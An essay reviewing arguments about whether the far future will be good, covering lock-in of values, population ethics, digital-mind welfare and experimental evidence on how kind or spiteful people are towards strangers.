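One country starts at 1.05 and its rival at 1. When the rival has grown to 10 times its original size, the leader is 1.9 times as large as the rival. When the rival has grown to 20 times, the leader is 21 times as large. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the lead would have stayed at 5 per cent. The equation ignores that real rivals would buy, copy or steal the leader's technology, so it shows only how a small lead could become decisive if those attempts failed. Christiano's model leaves out the possibility that large owners grow faster than small ones, in which case their shares would not hold steady.

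Those in power would also have defensible reasons to tighten their control. New biological weapons or highly persuasive ideologies might threaten everyone, and MacAskill notes that measures such as widespread surveillance could reduce the danger but also make rulers harder to remove. Longer lives would give even purely selfish rulers a reason to keep power indefinitely. MacAskill grants that a dictator might later give up power or reflect carefully on his values, but thinks this is less likely without opponents to argue with. He also expects dictators to be crueller than average, a claim that depends on evidence about the character of people who seek power.

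Space settlement could make an early advantage permanent. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If star systems are easy to defend, their first owners can keep them. Letting whoever arrives first claim a star system would favour whoever was strongest at the time, and auctioning star systems would favour whoever was richest.

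### Preserving many people's values

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's thought experiment requires the whole present mixture of human values to survive in roughly its present proportions. A successful lock-in could easily fail to meet this condition. For example, a galaxy ruled by copies of Stalin would preserve the values of only one person.

The institution would have to represent many people's values. If the world voted on a single constitution, a majority of 60 per cent might get everything and the other 40 per cent nothing. Dividing resources would preserve more of the mixture. People with different moral views could then trade, each giving way on what mattered less to them, though powerless beings would still be excluded. MacAskill counts the loss of such trades among the harms of dictatorship.

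Fixed rules, however, would not fix the proportion of minds holding each value. Under a constitution that guaranteed free speech and free reproduction, some values would still spread faster than others. To prevent this, the institution would have to control how many minds of each kind existed and stop them from persuading one another. Few people would want their values preserved this way. A fair procedure for living together and changing one's mind is more attractive to preserve, though it does not guarantee that kindness will remain as common as it is now.

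Room for correction is also necessary because the original values may be wrong. Madison owned slaves, and the Constitution he helped to write required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. An AGI that enforced the framers' intentions exactly would have kept enforcing that clause. But a faction could use any power to amend a constitution to take control of it. If there were a 1 per cent chance each century that a faction would use the amendment process to abolish that process, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. A civilisation that wanted to remain correctable might therefore have to lock in the right to make corrections and leave most other things open to change.

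None of this would help if one group seized control before the institution existed. While several powers need each other's consent, each has a reason to bargain over whose values the constitution will protect. But once the strongest power can enforce a constitution alone, the others can offer it very little in return for protecting their values too.

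## The case that present values would not be enough

Suppose the strongest powers agreed on a constitution that preserved the whole present mixture of values for as long as civilisation lasted, so that kind people still outnumbered cruel ones in a billion years. Some critics could still doubt that the future would be good. A happy majority might live alongside a minority in agony. Kind people might overlook beings who can suffer, as they do now. And a really good world might require so many things to go right that people with good intentions would rarely achieve it.

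Terrible lives and neglected beings could make the future worse than an empty universe. Failing to get everything right would more likely leave the future good, but much less good than it could have been.

### Happy majorities and terrible lives

DiGiovanni argues that on some moral views the future could be bad even if it contained vastly more happiness than suffering. He finds it plausible that astronomically many beings will have lives dominated by misery, though many more will have neutral or happy ones. If one in a million of 10^30 future lives were unbearable, that would be 10^24 lives, about ten trillion times the number of humans who have ever lived.

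Whether the happy lives make up for this is a question in *population ethics*, the branch of moral philosophy that compares worlds with different numbers of people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mostly add up everyone's welfare, an approach that philosophers call the *total view*. In 2003 the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius described an uncomfortable implication of this view, the *Very Repugnant Conclusion*. World A contains only very happy people. World B contains a larger number of people who do nothing but suffer, and an enormous number whose lives are barely worth living. If the enormous number is large enough, B is better than A on the total view. For example:

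- World A: 10 billion people at +100 each, a total of 1 trillion
- World B: 20 billion people at −100 each and 4 trillion people at +1 each, a total of 2 trillion

Giving suffering extra weight doesn't solve the problem. If a unit of misery counted ten times as much as a unit of happiness, the misery in B would come to −20 trillion, but 22 trillion people at +1 would again make B better. DiGiovanni therefore defends a stronger view, on which no amount of happiness can outweigh sufficiently intense suffering. He also mentions a view on which additional happy lives add less and less value, while each additional miserable life is as bad as the last. On either view, a huge future with a tiny proportion of terrible lives could be worse than no future.

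Kind people might well create such a future knowingly. Parents have children although they know a few children will have terrible lives, and hardly anyone thinks humanity should stop reproducing for that reason. DiGiovanni distrusts this attitude because a species that refused such trades would be much less likely to survive. This argument has the same weakness as Buhler's evolutionary argument against optimism, since a plausible story about how selection could have produced a belief isn't evidence that it did.

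Defenders of the total view can reply that the alternative is at least as hard to accept. If pain above 8 on a ten-point scale takes priority over any amount of milder pain, then preventing one minute of pain at 8.1 matters more than preventing a billion years of pain at 7.9. The same problem arises wherever the line is drawn. DiGiovanni answers that the total view has a similar problem, because a series of small steps can lead someone who holds it to give up a certain good future for a tiny chance of an immensely better one.

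Both points seem right, and Arrhenius's other work suggests that neither side can easily avoid repugnant implications. He proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy every principle on a short list, though each looks undeniable on its own. One repugnant implication is therefore a weak reason to abandon a theory unless a rival does better. A commenter on DiGiovanni's critique notes that the proofs assume a finite number of slight steps can lead from a very good life to a very bad one. People who think that some suffering is beyond compensation can deny this, but then they have to say where between the two lives the gap lies.

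The Very Repugnant Conclusion also does not show that a future containing agony would be worse than an empty universe. It compares two inhabited worlds, and someone can prefer A to B while thinking B better than nothing. The lives that make up for the agony in B are also barely good, and a person who objects mainly to that might still welcome a world with a million wonderful lives for each terrible one. DiGiovanni's conclusion depends on the claim that even wonderful lives cannot compensate for agony, which most people who value happiness would probably reject.

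### Harm without malice

Terrible lives can exist without anyone wanting them to. Sadists cause suffering at their own expense, and other people try to stop them. But when an indifferent producer causes suffering as a by-product of something many people want to buy, the harm grows with the market and few people object. In *Better Futures*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that the suffering on farms today may outweigh most or all of the gains humans have made in their own wellbeing.

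DiGiovanni imagines someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in the suffering that humans cause. This person would have been right that humans would treat one another better, but badly wrong about suffering, because factory farming grew enormously over the following century. DiGiovanni thinks the same could happen with artificial minds, which people would find even harder to sympathize with than animals. In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) likewise warn that a lack of moral consideration already seriously harms many sentient beings and could harm an astronomical number in the future.

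Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, which studies the moral circle, sees the suffering of farmed and wild animals as evidence both for and against a good future. If the suffering is unintended, it supports the claim that people mostly want good things. But farming and life in the wild are also among the largest sources of suffering on Earth, which suggests that what people want matters less than it seems. One can also dispute whether the suffering is unintended, since people could reduce it and choose not to.

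In Anthis's account, much depends on whether the beings who can suffer will also have the power to protect themselves. A worker can resign and a citizen can vote, but a mind that its owner built for one task may be able to do neither. Most of the uses owners might have for such minds involve no wish to hurt them. Even a machine that served human values perfectly would care about other beings only as much as humans did.

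In *Animals and Longtermism*, Horta and Rozas (2024) argue that indifference could increase both the number of animals people use and the harm done to each. Settlers might also spread wildlife to other planets, perhaps out of love for nature. DiGiovanni supposes only a one in a million chance that they fill a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife, or run simulations on that scale. The expected result is still one extra Earth's worth of wild animals. If most wild animals have bad lives, that is a great deal of expected suffering. But a one in a million chance that settlers fill those planets with happy beings would count just as much, so this calculation can't show whether to expect more happiness or more suffering overall.

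Anthis scored the arguments on each side and added up the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent, weakly positive 30 per cent, and almost never highly positive. He warns readers not to put much trust in such numbers. They record subjective judgements about overlapping arguments and are weak evidence of how often real civilisations would turn out well. But they show that someone can take good intentions seriously and still not expect a very good future.

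Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that side-effects could outweigh intended benefits, and add that some of the most discussed risks of astronomical suffering involve such side-effects. They answer that even slight concern would do much to prevent such suffering, but this depends on what it costs to act on that concern. For example, people willing to give up 2 per cent of their output to spare their artificial workers from suffering could give them all good lives if contented workers cost 1 per cent more, but might do nothing if they cost 5 per cent more.

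Preventing suffering in digital minds might cost little, because their designers could change what they need, whereas a farmer has to work with the body and needs that evolution gave a chicken. Anthis allows that builders might leave out the capacity to suffer if it wasn't useful. This is the best reply to the argument from side-effects, but it assumes builders can tell which systems suffer. A kind engineer who wrongly believed her machines felt nothing would see no reason to spend even 1 per cent on their welfare.

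### Getting many things right at once

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a world that avoided these harms might still achieve only a small part of what was possible. Their example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live almost as they like, with no war and very little animal suffering.

They measure value by comparing gambles. The "best feasible" future is one at the 99.99th percentile of what humanity might achieve. A future is half as good as that if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 50 per cent chance of extinction. A "mostly-great" future is more than half as good as the best feasible one.

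A pleasant world might achieve less than half of its potential value without its inhabitants noticing. They might fill it with blissful minds when friendship and understanding also matter, or spend their resources on friendship and understanding when only bliss matters. Digital minds raise a similar difficulty, because no policy towards them is safe on every reasonable moral view. If humans own them, enormous numbers of contented minds might live in servitude, which may be wrong in itself. If they can vote, they might soon outnumber humans and take control, which would be a great loss if human values are distinctively important.

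Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future might be the product of several factors of this kind. Suppose that each factor has a score between 0 and 1, and that a civilisation scores 0.8 on all of them. If value were the average of the scores, it would be 80 per cent of the maximum however many factors there were. If value is the product, five factors leave

0.8^5 = 0.33

or 33 per cent, and ten factors leave 11 per cent.

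| Number of factors | Value if every score is 0.8 | Score needed on each for half the value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.97 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a harsher version, in which each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the average future has about 3 per cent of the maximum value, and a future better than 99.9 per cent of others has only 48 per cent.

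The result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be good at deciding how to use space. Suppose that in half of all futures people score 1 on all ten factors, and in the other half they score 0.6 on all ten. The average score on each factor is still 0.8, but the expected value is 50 per cent of the maximum instead of 11 per cent. The number of factors also depends partly on how one divides them, so the multiplication is only as informative as the reasons for choosing the factors and their scores. If someone splits a factor that scores 0.8 into two and gives each part 0.8, their product is 0.64 instead of 0.8, although nothing in the world has changed.

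In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky gave an earlier version of this argument. He imagined a mind that had almost every human value but lacked boredom, and so might replay a single optimised experience until the end of time. He concluded that a future whose makers did not inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. This is a reason to worry about partial inheritance, especially by machines, and it makes the complete transfer in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's thought experiment look more attractive. Moorhouse and MacAskill go further. They think people with all their present values could still miss most of what is valuable.

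### Which moral views set a narrow target

The total view is multiplicative, since total welfare is the number of beings times their average welfare. Twenty billion galaxies may be within reach, so a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Settling every reachable galaxy would not be enough either, because the best use of a resource may be far better than a typical good use. In a survey that Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. These reports are weak evidence about minds nobody has built, but they suggest that most pleasant experiences are far below the maximum. Value is also multiplicative, at any scale, if happiness, autonomy and diversity are worth little without one another, as some views hold.

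A view on which goods simply add up, so that more of one can replace another, is more forgiving about the mixture. A view on which enough is enough is more forgiving about scale. Take one on which x star systems of flourishing people are worth

x / (x + 1)

so that one flourishing system achieves half of the maximum and a billion achieve almost all of it. Common-sense utopia would then be about half as good as anything could be.

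Even on this view, the target can be narrow, depending on how we count bad things. Suppose a civilisation fills 10^22 star systems, and all of them flourish except one, which is as bad as each of the others is good. If we apply the formula to the good and the bad separately and then subtract, we get almost 1 minus 0.5, so the one bad system removes about half of the possible value. If we subtract first and then apply the formula, the value is almost 1.

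Subtracting first gives the easygoing answer, but it also has odd results. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled a million galaxies of flourishing, the total would be zero, the same as extinction. Adding one flourishing star system would then raise it to half of the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are "fussy". They identify serious problems with easygoing views, but fussy views also have an implausible consequence. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject the scale on which common-sense utopia scores so badly.

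Compromising between these views is hard. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who splits her credence equally among three views. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best future on the first view and 0.8 on each of the other two. Its average value is 0.53, which would make it mostly great, but this assumes that the stakes are equal on all three views. If the best future mattered ten times as much on the first view, the weighted average would be only 0.13, and there is no agreed way to choose the weights.

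Whichever view is right, the argument is about how far a future falls short of the best feasible one. The model multiplies factors between 0 and 1, so it never gives a negative value and cannot show that a future would be worse than extinction. A world with 11 per cent of the best feasible value could still be far better than the present one. Hitting a narrow target is also not improbable if people aim at it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers design them. The comparison holds only if future people would know what to aim at, or if those who did could bargain for it.

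### Whether bad worlds are simpler than good ones

DiGiovanni thinks bad outcomes have fewer requirements than good ones. He asks readers to compare two worlds described by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, one containing only intense mindless pleasure and the other only intense physical pain. The world of pleasure seems good but not very good, while the world of pain seems terrible. If a good world needs friendship, knowledge and freedom as well as pleasure, but a terrible one needs only pain, terrible worlds may be easier to produce.

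Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that minds built purely for bliss would outweigh neglect, but this hope is weaker for someone who doesn't consider such minds very valuable. That person would want altruists to create rich lives instead, which might take many times more resources than creating simple misery. Kind people could then use far more resources than cruel people and still do less good than the cruel people did harm.

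Suppose that a very good future requires ten independent conditions, each with an 80 per cent chance. All ten hold in about 11 per cent of futures. If such a future is worth +100 and every other future is worth −5, the expected value is

0.107 × 100 − 0.893 × 5 = +6.3

If the other futures are worth −15, the expected total is −2.7, and it changes sign when they are worth about −12. The sign therefore depends on how bad the failures are as well as on the number of conditions. DiGiovanni accepts that rare ideal futures might contain enough value to make the expected total positive.

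Most failures need not be bad at all. A world of contented people who were all alike would lack diversity, but nobody would have to suffer. Pain may be simple, but someone would still have to fill a world with it deliberately or let it happen as a by-product. Pleasure may be just as simple, so for people who care only about how experiences feel, the two may be equally easy to produce. DiGiovanni grants that his argument is weaker for them, and for anyone who thinks simple pleasures cancel simple pains even if those pleasures add little to an ideal world. It is strongest for someone who wants a rich and complicated future, gives little credit for anything less, and expects the less successful futures to contain much neglected suffering.

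## What people now intend towards others

Anyone who argues that human goodwill will lead to a good future needs some idea of how much goodwill there is. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that most people intend to help others more than to harm them, but support this only with general observations. Economists and psychologists have measured both tendencies, mostly by giving people money they can use to help or hurt a stranger.

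Economists say a person has *social preferences* if what happens to others affects how much the person values an outcome. Fehr and Charness (2024) write this as a utility function U(π₁, π₂), where π₁ is the person's own payoff and π₂ is someone else's. If U rises with π₂, the person will give up money to make the other better off. If U falls as π₂ rises, the person will give up money to hurt them. This is close to the distinction between positive and negative preferences about others, except that experimenters see only choices, and they can't tell from a choice alone whether someone gives because they care or to look generous.

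### Giving money away

In the *dictator game*, one player receives some money and decides how much to pass to a stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish player would keep everything. *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (Christoph Engel, 2011) combined 616 versions of the game from 129 papers. Players gave away 28 per cent of the money on average. About 36 per cent of players gave nothing, 17 per cent gave half and 5 per cent gave everything.

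Most of these players were students dividing small sums, and the game allows them only to give or to keep. In 2007 the economist John List changed this by letting some players also take money from the stranger. About seven in ten players gave something in the ordinary game, but only about one in ten did when they could take up to five dollars, and on average players took money. Engel found no significant effect of such an option across the studies he combined. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked his analysis and confirmed it except on this point, finding that the option to take significantly reduced giving. The players who took money were greedy rather than cruel, but their behaviour suggests that much of the giving in the ordinary game comes from a wish to do what seems expected.

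People give a smaller share of larger sums, but they still give some. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, 516 people entered a lottery for 5, 100 or 1,000 euros and decided beforehand how much of the prize they would donate to charity if they won. With a small prize, the most common choice was to donate all of it, but this choice disappeared as the prize grew. People still promised about 20 per cent of 1,000 euros, which was roughly a month's pay for people of their age. Promising part of a prize one may never win is easier than giving money one already has, so the share people would actually give could be lower.

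Ryan Dwyer and colleagues avoided this problem in *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (2023), because two wealthy donors actually gave 10,000 dollars to each of 200 people in seven countries. The recipients spent an average of over 6,400 dollars on things that benefited others, including nearly 1,700 dollars in gifts to charity. The researchers asked half of the recipients to post about their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. The two groups were about equally generous, which counts against the idea that people gave mainly to impress an audience, though everyone knew the researchers would see how they spent the money.

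The main weakness is who took part. Big Think reports that the team recruited people through the social media channels of TED, an organisation that publishes talks on ideas and social causes, and told them to spend everything within three months. TED's followers may be unusually idealistic, and the deadline prevented participants from saving. Having just received a large gift from a stranger may also have made them want to pass some of it on. Charitable giving in the United States has been about 2 per cent of national income for decades, so people are far less generous with earned money than these recipients were with a windfall.

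### What people say they value

Surveys reach many more people than experiments but depend on what people say about themselves. Armin Falk and colleagues (2018) questioned 80,000 people in 76 countries for the Global Preferences Survey. They measured altruism by asking how willing people were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros they would donate. Altruism varied far more between people in the same country than between countries. The survey's scores are relative to the world average, so they can show who is more altruistic than whom, but not whether the average person is kind.

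The survey is also relevant to Christiano's hope that patient people will be kind. Falk and colleagues found that patience had a correlation of only about 0.1 with altruism, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a similarly small correlation with people's willingness to punish unfair treatment even when doing so leaves them worse off. These figures suggest that selection for patience would slightly increase both generosity and vengefulness. However, the patience questions were about waiting months for money, and people who plan for future centuries might be different.

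In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared how people in more than 50 countries ranked ten kinds of value. They surveyed teachers and students, as well as representative samples in 13 of the countries. Almost everywhere, people ranked benevolence at or near the top, and power, which includes dominance over others, at or near the bottom. Schwartz and Bardi define benevolence as concern for the people one deals with regularly. Concern for everyone, which they call universalism, also ranked high.

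People's rankings of the values on Schwartz's list are some of the best evidence that kindness is a common ideal across cultures. But people know which answers sound admirable, and ranking benevolence first requires no sacrifice. They also couldn't rank cruelty or revenge, because the list contains no such values. The results show that people prefer kindness to dominance, pleasure and tradition as a guiding principle, but we can learn little from them about how many people also enjoy seeing an enemy suffer.

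Reports of recent behaviour are somewhat better evidence than reports of ideals. The *World Happiness Report 2025* uses polls in which Gallup asks people in over 140 countries whether they donated money, volunteered or helped a stranger in the past month. The Charities Aid Foundation estimated from the same questions that nearly three quarters of the world's adults did at least one of these in a typical month of 2023. But giving directions to a tourist counts as much as donating a month's wages, and Gallup does not ask whether people hurt or humiliated anyone.

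### Lost wallets

People in a laboratory know they are being studied. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), avoided this by handing in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. An assistant gave each wallet to an employee at the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, museum or other public place, said he had found it in the street, and left. The wallets were transparent card cases containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also contained US$13.45 in local currency.

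Employees wrote to the owners of 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, 94.15 dollars. Employees in those countries reported 46 per cent of the wallets with no money, 61 per cent of those with the small sum and 72 per cent of those with the large one. When the researchers asked 299 non-experts to predict the American results, 64 per cent wrongly expected reporting to fall as the sum increased, and 18 per cent correctly expected it to rise. Among 279 leading economists, 49 per cent expected a fall and 29 per cent a rise.

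Most of this effect does not seem to come from kindness. Fear of punishment is also an unlikely explanation, because security cameras, bystanders and state laws on lost property made no meaningful difference. When Cohn and colleagues asked people how much keeping each wallet would feel like stealing, the ratings rose with the amount of money. The wish not to be a thief is self-regarding, even though acting on it benefits the owner.

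The key gives a better measure of concern for the owner because it was worthless to anyone else. In the same three countries, people were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money and a key than one with the same money and no key, although keeping the wallet with the key did not feel noticeably more like theft. Concern for the owner therefore changed the behaviour of roughly one person in eleven. Others may also have cared about the owner but would have made the same choice with or without the key.

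The results are limited to employees at work, who may have had rules for lost property, and count only those who sent an email. Reporting rates ranged from 14 per cent in China to 76 per cent in the highest country. In response, more than 100 staff and students from 14 Chinese universities repeated the experiment at 500 sites in ten cities. According to the Chinese news portal NetEase, only 27.4 per cent of owners received an email, but the team recovered 77.8 per cent of the wallets, apparently because many employees had kept them safe for the owners to collect. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe* entry classes the replication as mixed, since the email rates resembled the original ones. The comparison between countries is therefore doubtful, but the effect of the key does not depend on it.

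### Paying to harm others

The closest counterpart to the dictator game is the *joy of destruction* game, which Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh introduced in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009). Two students each had some money and could destroy part of the other's, but gained nothing by doing so. When each could see what the other had done, they destroyed money in fewer than a tenth of their decisions. In another version, the computer also destroyed money at random, so a victim could not tell whether the other player was to blame, and students destroyed money in almost 40 per cent of their decisions.

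The sample was small, and some students may have destroyed money out of boredom or because the game offered little else to do. In a later experiment, Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann (2011) made destruction slightly costly. Each player had 10 tokens and could pay 1 to destroy 5 of the other player's. About 11 per cent did so openly, and about 26 per cent did so when the loss could have been due to chance. It therefore seems that only a minority are hostile towards strangers, and that fear of discovery stops some of them from acting on it.

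Hardship may increase ill will. When Sebastian Prediger and colleagues (2014) ran a joy of destruction game with livestock farmers in Namibia, farmers from areas with poorer grazing were nearly twice as likely to destroy a partner's money as farmers from better areas. Edge's short essay *Antisocial Preferences* reports the economist Edward Miguel's finding that murders of alleged witches in rural Tanzania double when crops fail. The victims are usually elderly women, and the killers are usually relatives who blame them for the failure. The relatives also have one fewer person to feed, so it is unclear how many of these murders come from hatred and how many from hunger.

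If scarcity causes much of people's hostility, a richer future should contain less of it. But some hostility depends on who has more, and economic growth does not reduce the number of people who have less than somebody else. In experiments that vary which player is richer, people tend to care more about the other player's payoff when they are ahead, and some will pay to reduce that payoff when they are behind.

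In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter examined hostility towards people who had done nothing wrong. They had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a game in groups of four. Each token that a player put into a common pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 in total but the contributor lost 0.6. After each round, players could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. Players in every city punished members who contributed less than they did. In Athens, Muscat, Riyadh and some other cities, they also often punished members who had contributed as much or more, which was much rarer in Boston and Melbourne. This second kind of punishment was more common in countries where people trusted the rule of law less and were more tolerant of offences like tax evasion.

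These punishments show that people will pay to hurt someone generous, but not that hurting them was the goal in itself. The same groups played together for ten rounds, so a player who had been punished for contributing little may have retaliated against a generous member, guessing that this member was responsible. Some players may also have resented generous members for making them look bad.

Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus looked for cruelty more directly in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013). They asked 71 students to choose one of four unpleasant tasks: killing insects in a grinder, helping the experimenter to kill them, cleaning toilets, or putting a hand in ice water. A little over a quarter chose to kill the insects, and this group scored higher than the others on a questionnaire about enjoying cruelty. A hidden barrier kept the insects safe. In a second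 experiment, students could blast loud noise at an opponent who never retaliated. Some students with high sadism scores would do a boring task first to earn the chance.

Such small groups of students cannot show how common sadism is, and someone who grinds up an insect to avoid cleaning a toilet may be squeamish rather than cruel. The second experiment is more informative, because the sadistic students went out of their way to harm a person who had not provoked them. This is good evidence that some ordinary people have a weak preference for others' suffering.

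### Suffering that people think deserved

People admit more readily to wanting wrongdoers to suffer than to wanting anyone else to suffer. In *Why Do We Punish?* (2002), Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson studied the role of this wish in punishment by asking students to sentence imaginary criminals. They varied how serious and blameworthy the crime was, and how much a harsh sentence would deter others. The students said they approved of deterrence, but their sentences depended mostly on how much punishment the criminal seemed to deserve.

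Polls show that many people accept very severe punishment, but not that they want anyone to suffer. In recent Gallup polls, just over half of Americans favoured the death penalty for murder. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 62 per cent of American adults said they believed in hell, and most of those believers thought people there suffered physically. A supporter of the death penalty may want only to protect the public, and a believer may hope that hell is empty. Carlsmith and colleagues came closer to measuring the motive, but their students chose prison terms for fictional offenders, which is very different from wanting a real person to be in agony.

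The desire for retribution matters for the far future because people who have it see no reason to be ashamed of it. People who enjoy cruelty usually have to hide it, and laws can restrain them because most others disapprove, but people who think the wicked deserve to suffer may write the laws. Many perpetrators of the fanatical atrocities of the past two centuries believed their victims were guilty of something. A person can sincerely want all innocent people to flourish and also want his enemies to suffer, if he is sure they are guilty.

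A wish for someone to suffer is hard to weigh against kinder wishes. Suppose someone wishes eight billion people well and wants one murderer to suffer forever. If we count the people affected, his preferences are almost entirely kind. But if future technology could keep the murderer alive and in pain for a million years, the one hostile wish might matter more than many of the kind ones, which he may do nothing about. Punishments now end when the prisoner dies, if not before, so nobody has had to decide how long deserved suffering should last if death didn't end it.

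### From experiments to a ratio

On most of these measures, kindness is more common than hostility, but the same results can give very different ratios of one to the other. The ratios below use Engel's average gift of 28 per cent as the measure of kindness, and the game in which players paid 1 of their 10 tokens to destroy 5 as the measure of hostility. In the open version of that game, 11 per cent of players spent a tenth of their money, which is 1.1 per cent of all the players' money. They destroyed five times as much, or 5.5 per cent.

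| What one compares | Harm in the open | Harm that chance could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent by the helper or harmer | about 26 to 1 | about 11 to 1 |
| Effect on the other person's money | about 5 to 1 | about 2 to 1 |

None of these is an estimate of the true ratio. Players could give away everything in one game but spend only a tenth of their money on harm in the other, which makes people look kinder than they may be. The sums were also tiny. People who would give away a few tokens, or burn a few out of mischief, might neither help nor harm anyone if it cost them a week's wages.

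The difference between the columns matters because powerful future agents may have nobody to answer to. In the example, the chance to hide more than halves the ratio. Dwyer and colleagues' recipients were about as generous in private as in public, so secrecy may affect cruelty more than generosity, though the two experiments used very different people and sums. Enforcement also limits cruelty. Open cruelty between strangers is very rare partly because police, employers and neighbours would respond to it, so we cannot tell from everyday behaviour how people would treat beings whom no law protected.

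Kindness also depends on who receives it. Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu (2014) combined 212 comparisons and found that people cooperated more with members of their own group than with outsiders, on average by about a third of a standard deviation. At that rate, if half of people cooperated with an outsider, about 62 per cent would cooperate with a member of their own group. Even the strangers in the wallet experiment were not complete outsiders, because Cohn and colleagues gave them common local names and shopping lists in the local language. Most experiments also concern living people who can use money, so they do not test whether concern extends to animals or future people.

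Spending outside the laboratory avoids the problem of small stakes but brings back the problem of motive. Americans give roughly 550 billion dollars a year to charity, and their governments spend roughly 80 billion on prisons and jails. Suppose that all the charity is kind, and that some share s of the prison spending exists only because people want offenders to suffer. If we ignore everything else, the ratio of kind to hostile spending is

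550 / (80 × s)

which is 40 to 1 if s is 17 per cent, and 10 to 1 if s is 69 per cent. If only half of the charity were kind, with the rest buying donors status or a better church building, the same ratios would need shares of about 9 and 34 per cent. Nobody knows s. Carlsmith and colleagues' results suggest that desert has a large influence on sentences, but voters who want criminals to get what they deserve also want to be safe, and would pay for many of the same prisons for that reason alone.

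The evidence therefore fits either the 40 to 1 ratio of kindness to hostility that Brauner and Grosse-Holz guessed or the 10 to 1 that DiGiovanni prefers, depending on whether one counts retribution, hidden spite and gifts to one's own group. A much higher ratio, such as 1,000 to 1, is hard to defend, since a noticeable minority will pay to harm a stranger even in a trivial game. The evidence also counts against the view that hostility is as common as kindness, so anyone whose argument requires only that kindness be more common can be fairly confident. But the estimate for people who care only about preventing suffering changes sign at about 20 to 1, and existing measurements are far too rough to show whether the actual ratio is above or below that.

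Both guesses are about what future agents will do with their resources, and the experiments provide little evidence about this. We can't infer from a person giving a stranger 28 per cent of ten dollars that she would spend even 1 per cent of a galaxy on happy minds, or from players burning tokens that they would build a torture chamber. Mild spite may disappear when the harm becomes serious, because the spiteful person then feels pity. The desire for retribution could instead grow, since people usually want a worse punishment for a worse crime.

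### Who gains power

Averages matter less if a few people control most resources. In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that people with malevolent personalities are more likely than others to seek and gain power. They define malevolence as high levels of four related traits: psychopathy (callousness and lack of remorse), narcissism (a grandiose sense of one's own importance), Machiavellianism (cold manipulation of others) and sadism. They cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao as leaders who probably had such traits and who caused tens of millions of deaths.

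A list of the worst dictators cannot show how common malevolence is among leaders, because it includes only those who did the most harm. Studies of managers are a better guide. Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare (2010) assessed 203 managers and professionals whom American companies had picked for development programmes. About 4 per cent scored high enough to count as psychopathic, against perhaps 1 per cent of the general population. But that 4 per cent was only about eight people, and the companies taking part were not chosen at random.

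Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé (2019) combined many more studies and found that psychopathic traits had a correlation of only about 0.07 with becoming a leader. Even a small correlation has some effect at the top. Suppose both traits follow a bell curve, and take the one person in a thousand who rises furthest. On average, people at this level are 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in whatever makes someone a leader. Their expected level of psychopathy is then

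0.07 × 3.4 = 0.24

standard deviations above the mean. The most psychopathic 1 per cent of the population would make up a little under 2 per cent of such leaders. If the correlation were 0.3, they would make up about 9 per cent. The outcome depends on how strongly a particular route to power rewards ruthlessness, and an average over business managers and students says little about civil wars or palace coups.

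Ruthlessness can also backfire in organisations where people need allies. Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2020) measured the personalities of American students before they began their careers, and their power about 14 years later. Those who had been selfish, aggressive and manipulative had gained no more power than the rest. They intimidated people more, but others were less willing to work with them, and the two effects cancelled out. This is better evidence than a comparison of existing leaders, because later power could not have caused the students' earlier personalities. But the study concerns companies in a country with courts and labour markets, where a bully's colleagues can leave.

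The few studies of autocrats are less reassuring. Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros (2020) asked political scientists to rate the personalities of more than 150 politicians who had stood for election around the world, including 14 autocrats. The experts rated the autocrats as less agreeable and more narcissistic, psychopathic and Machiavellian than the other politicians. Experts who dislike autocracy may have inferred the rulers' characters from their politics, and researchers cannot get dictators to take a reliable personality test. Still, the difference is what one would expect if rivals in autocracies defeat each other by intimidation and betrayal.

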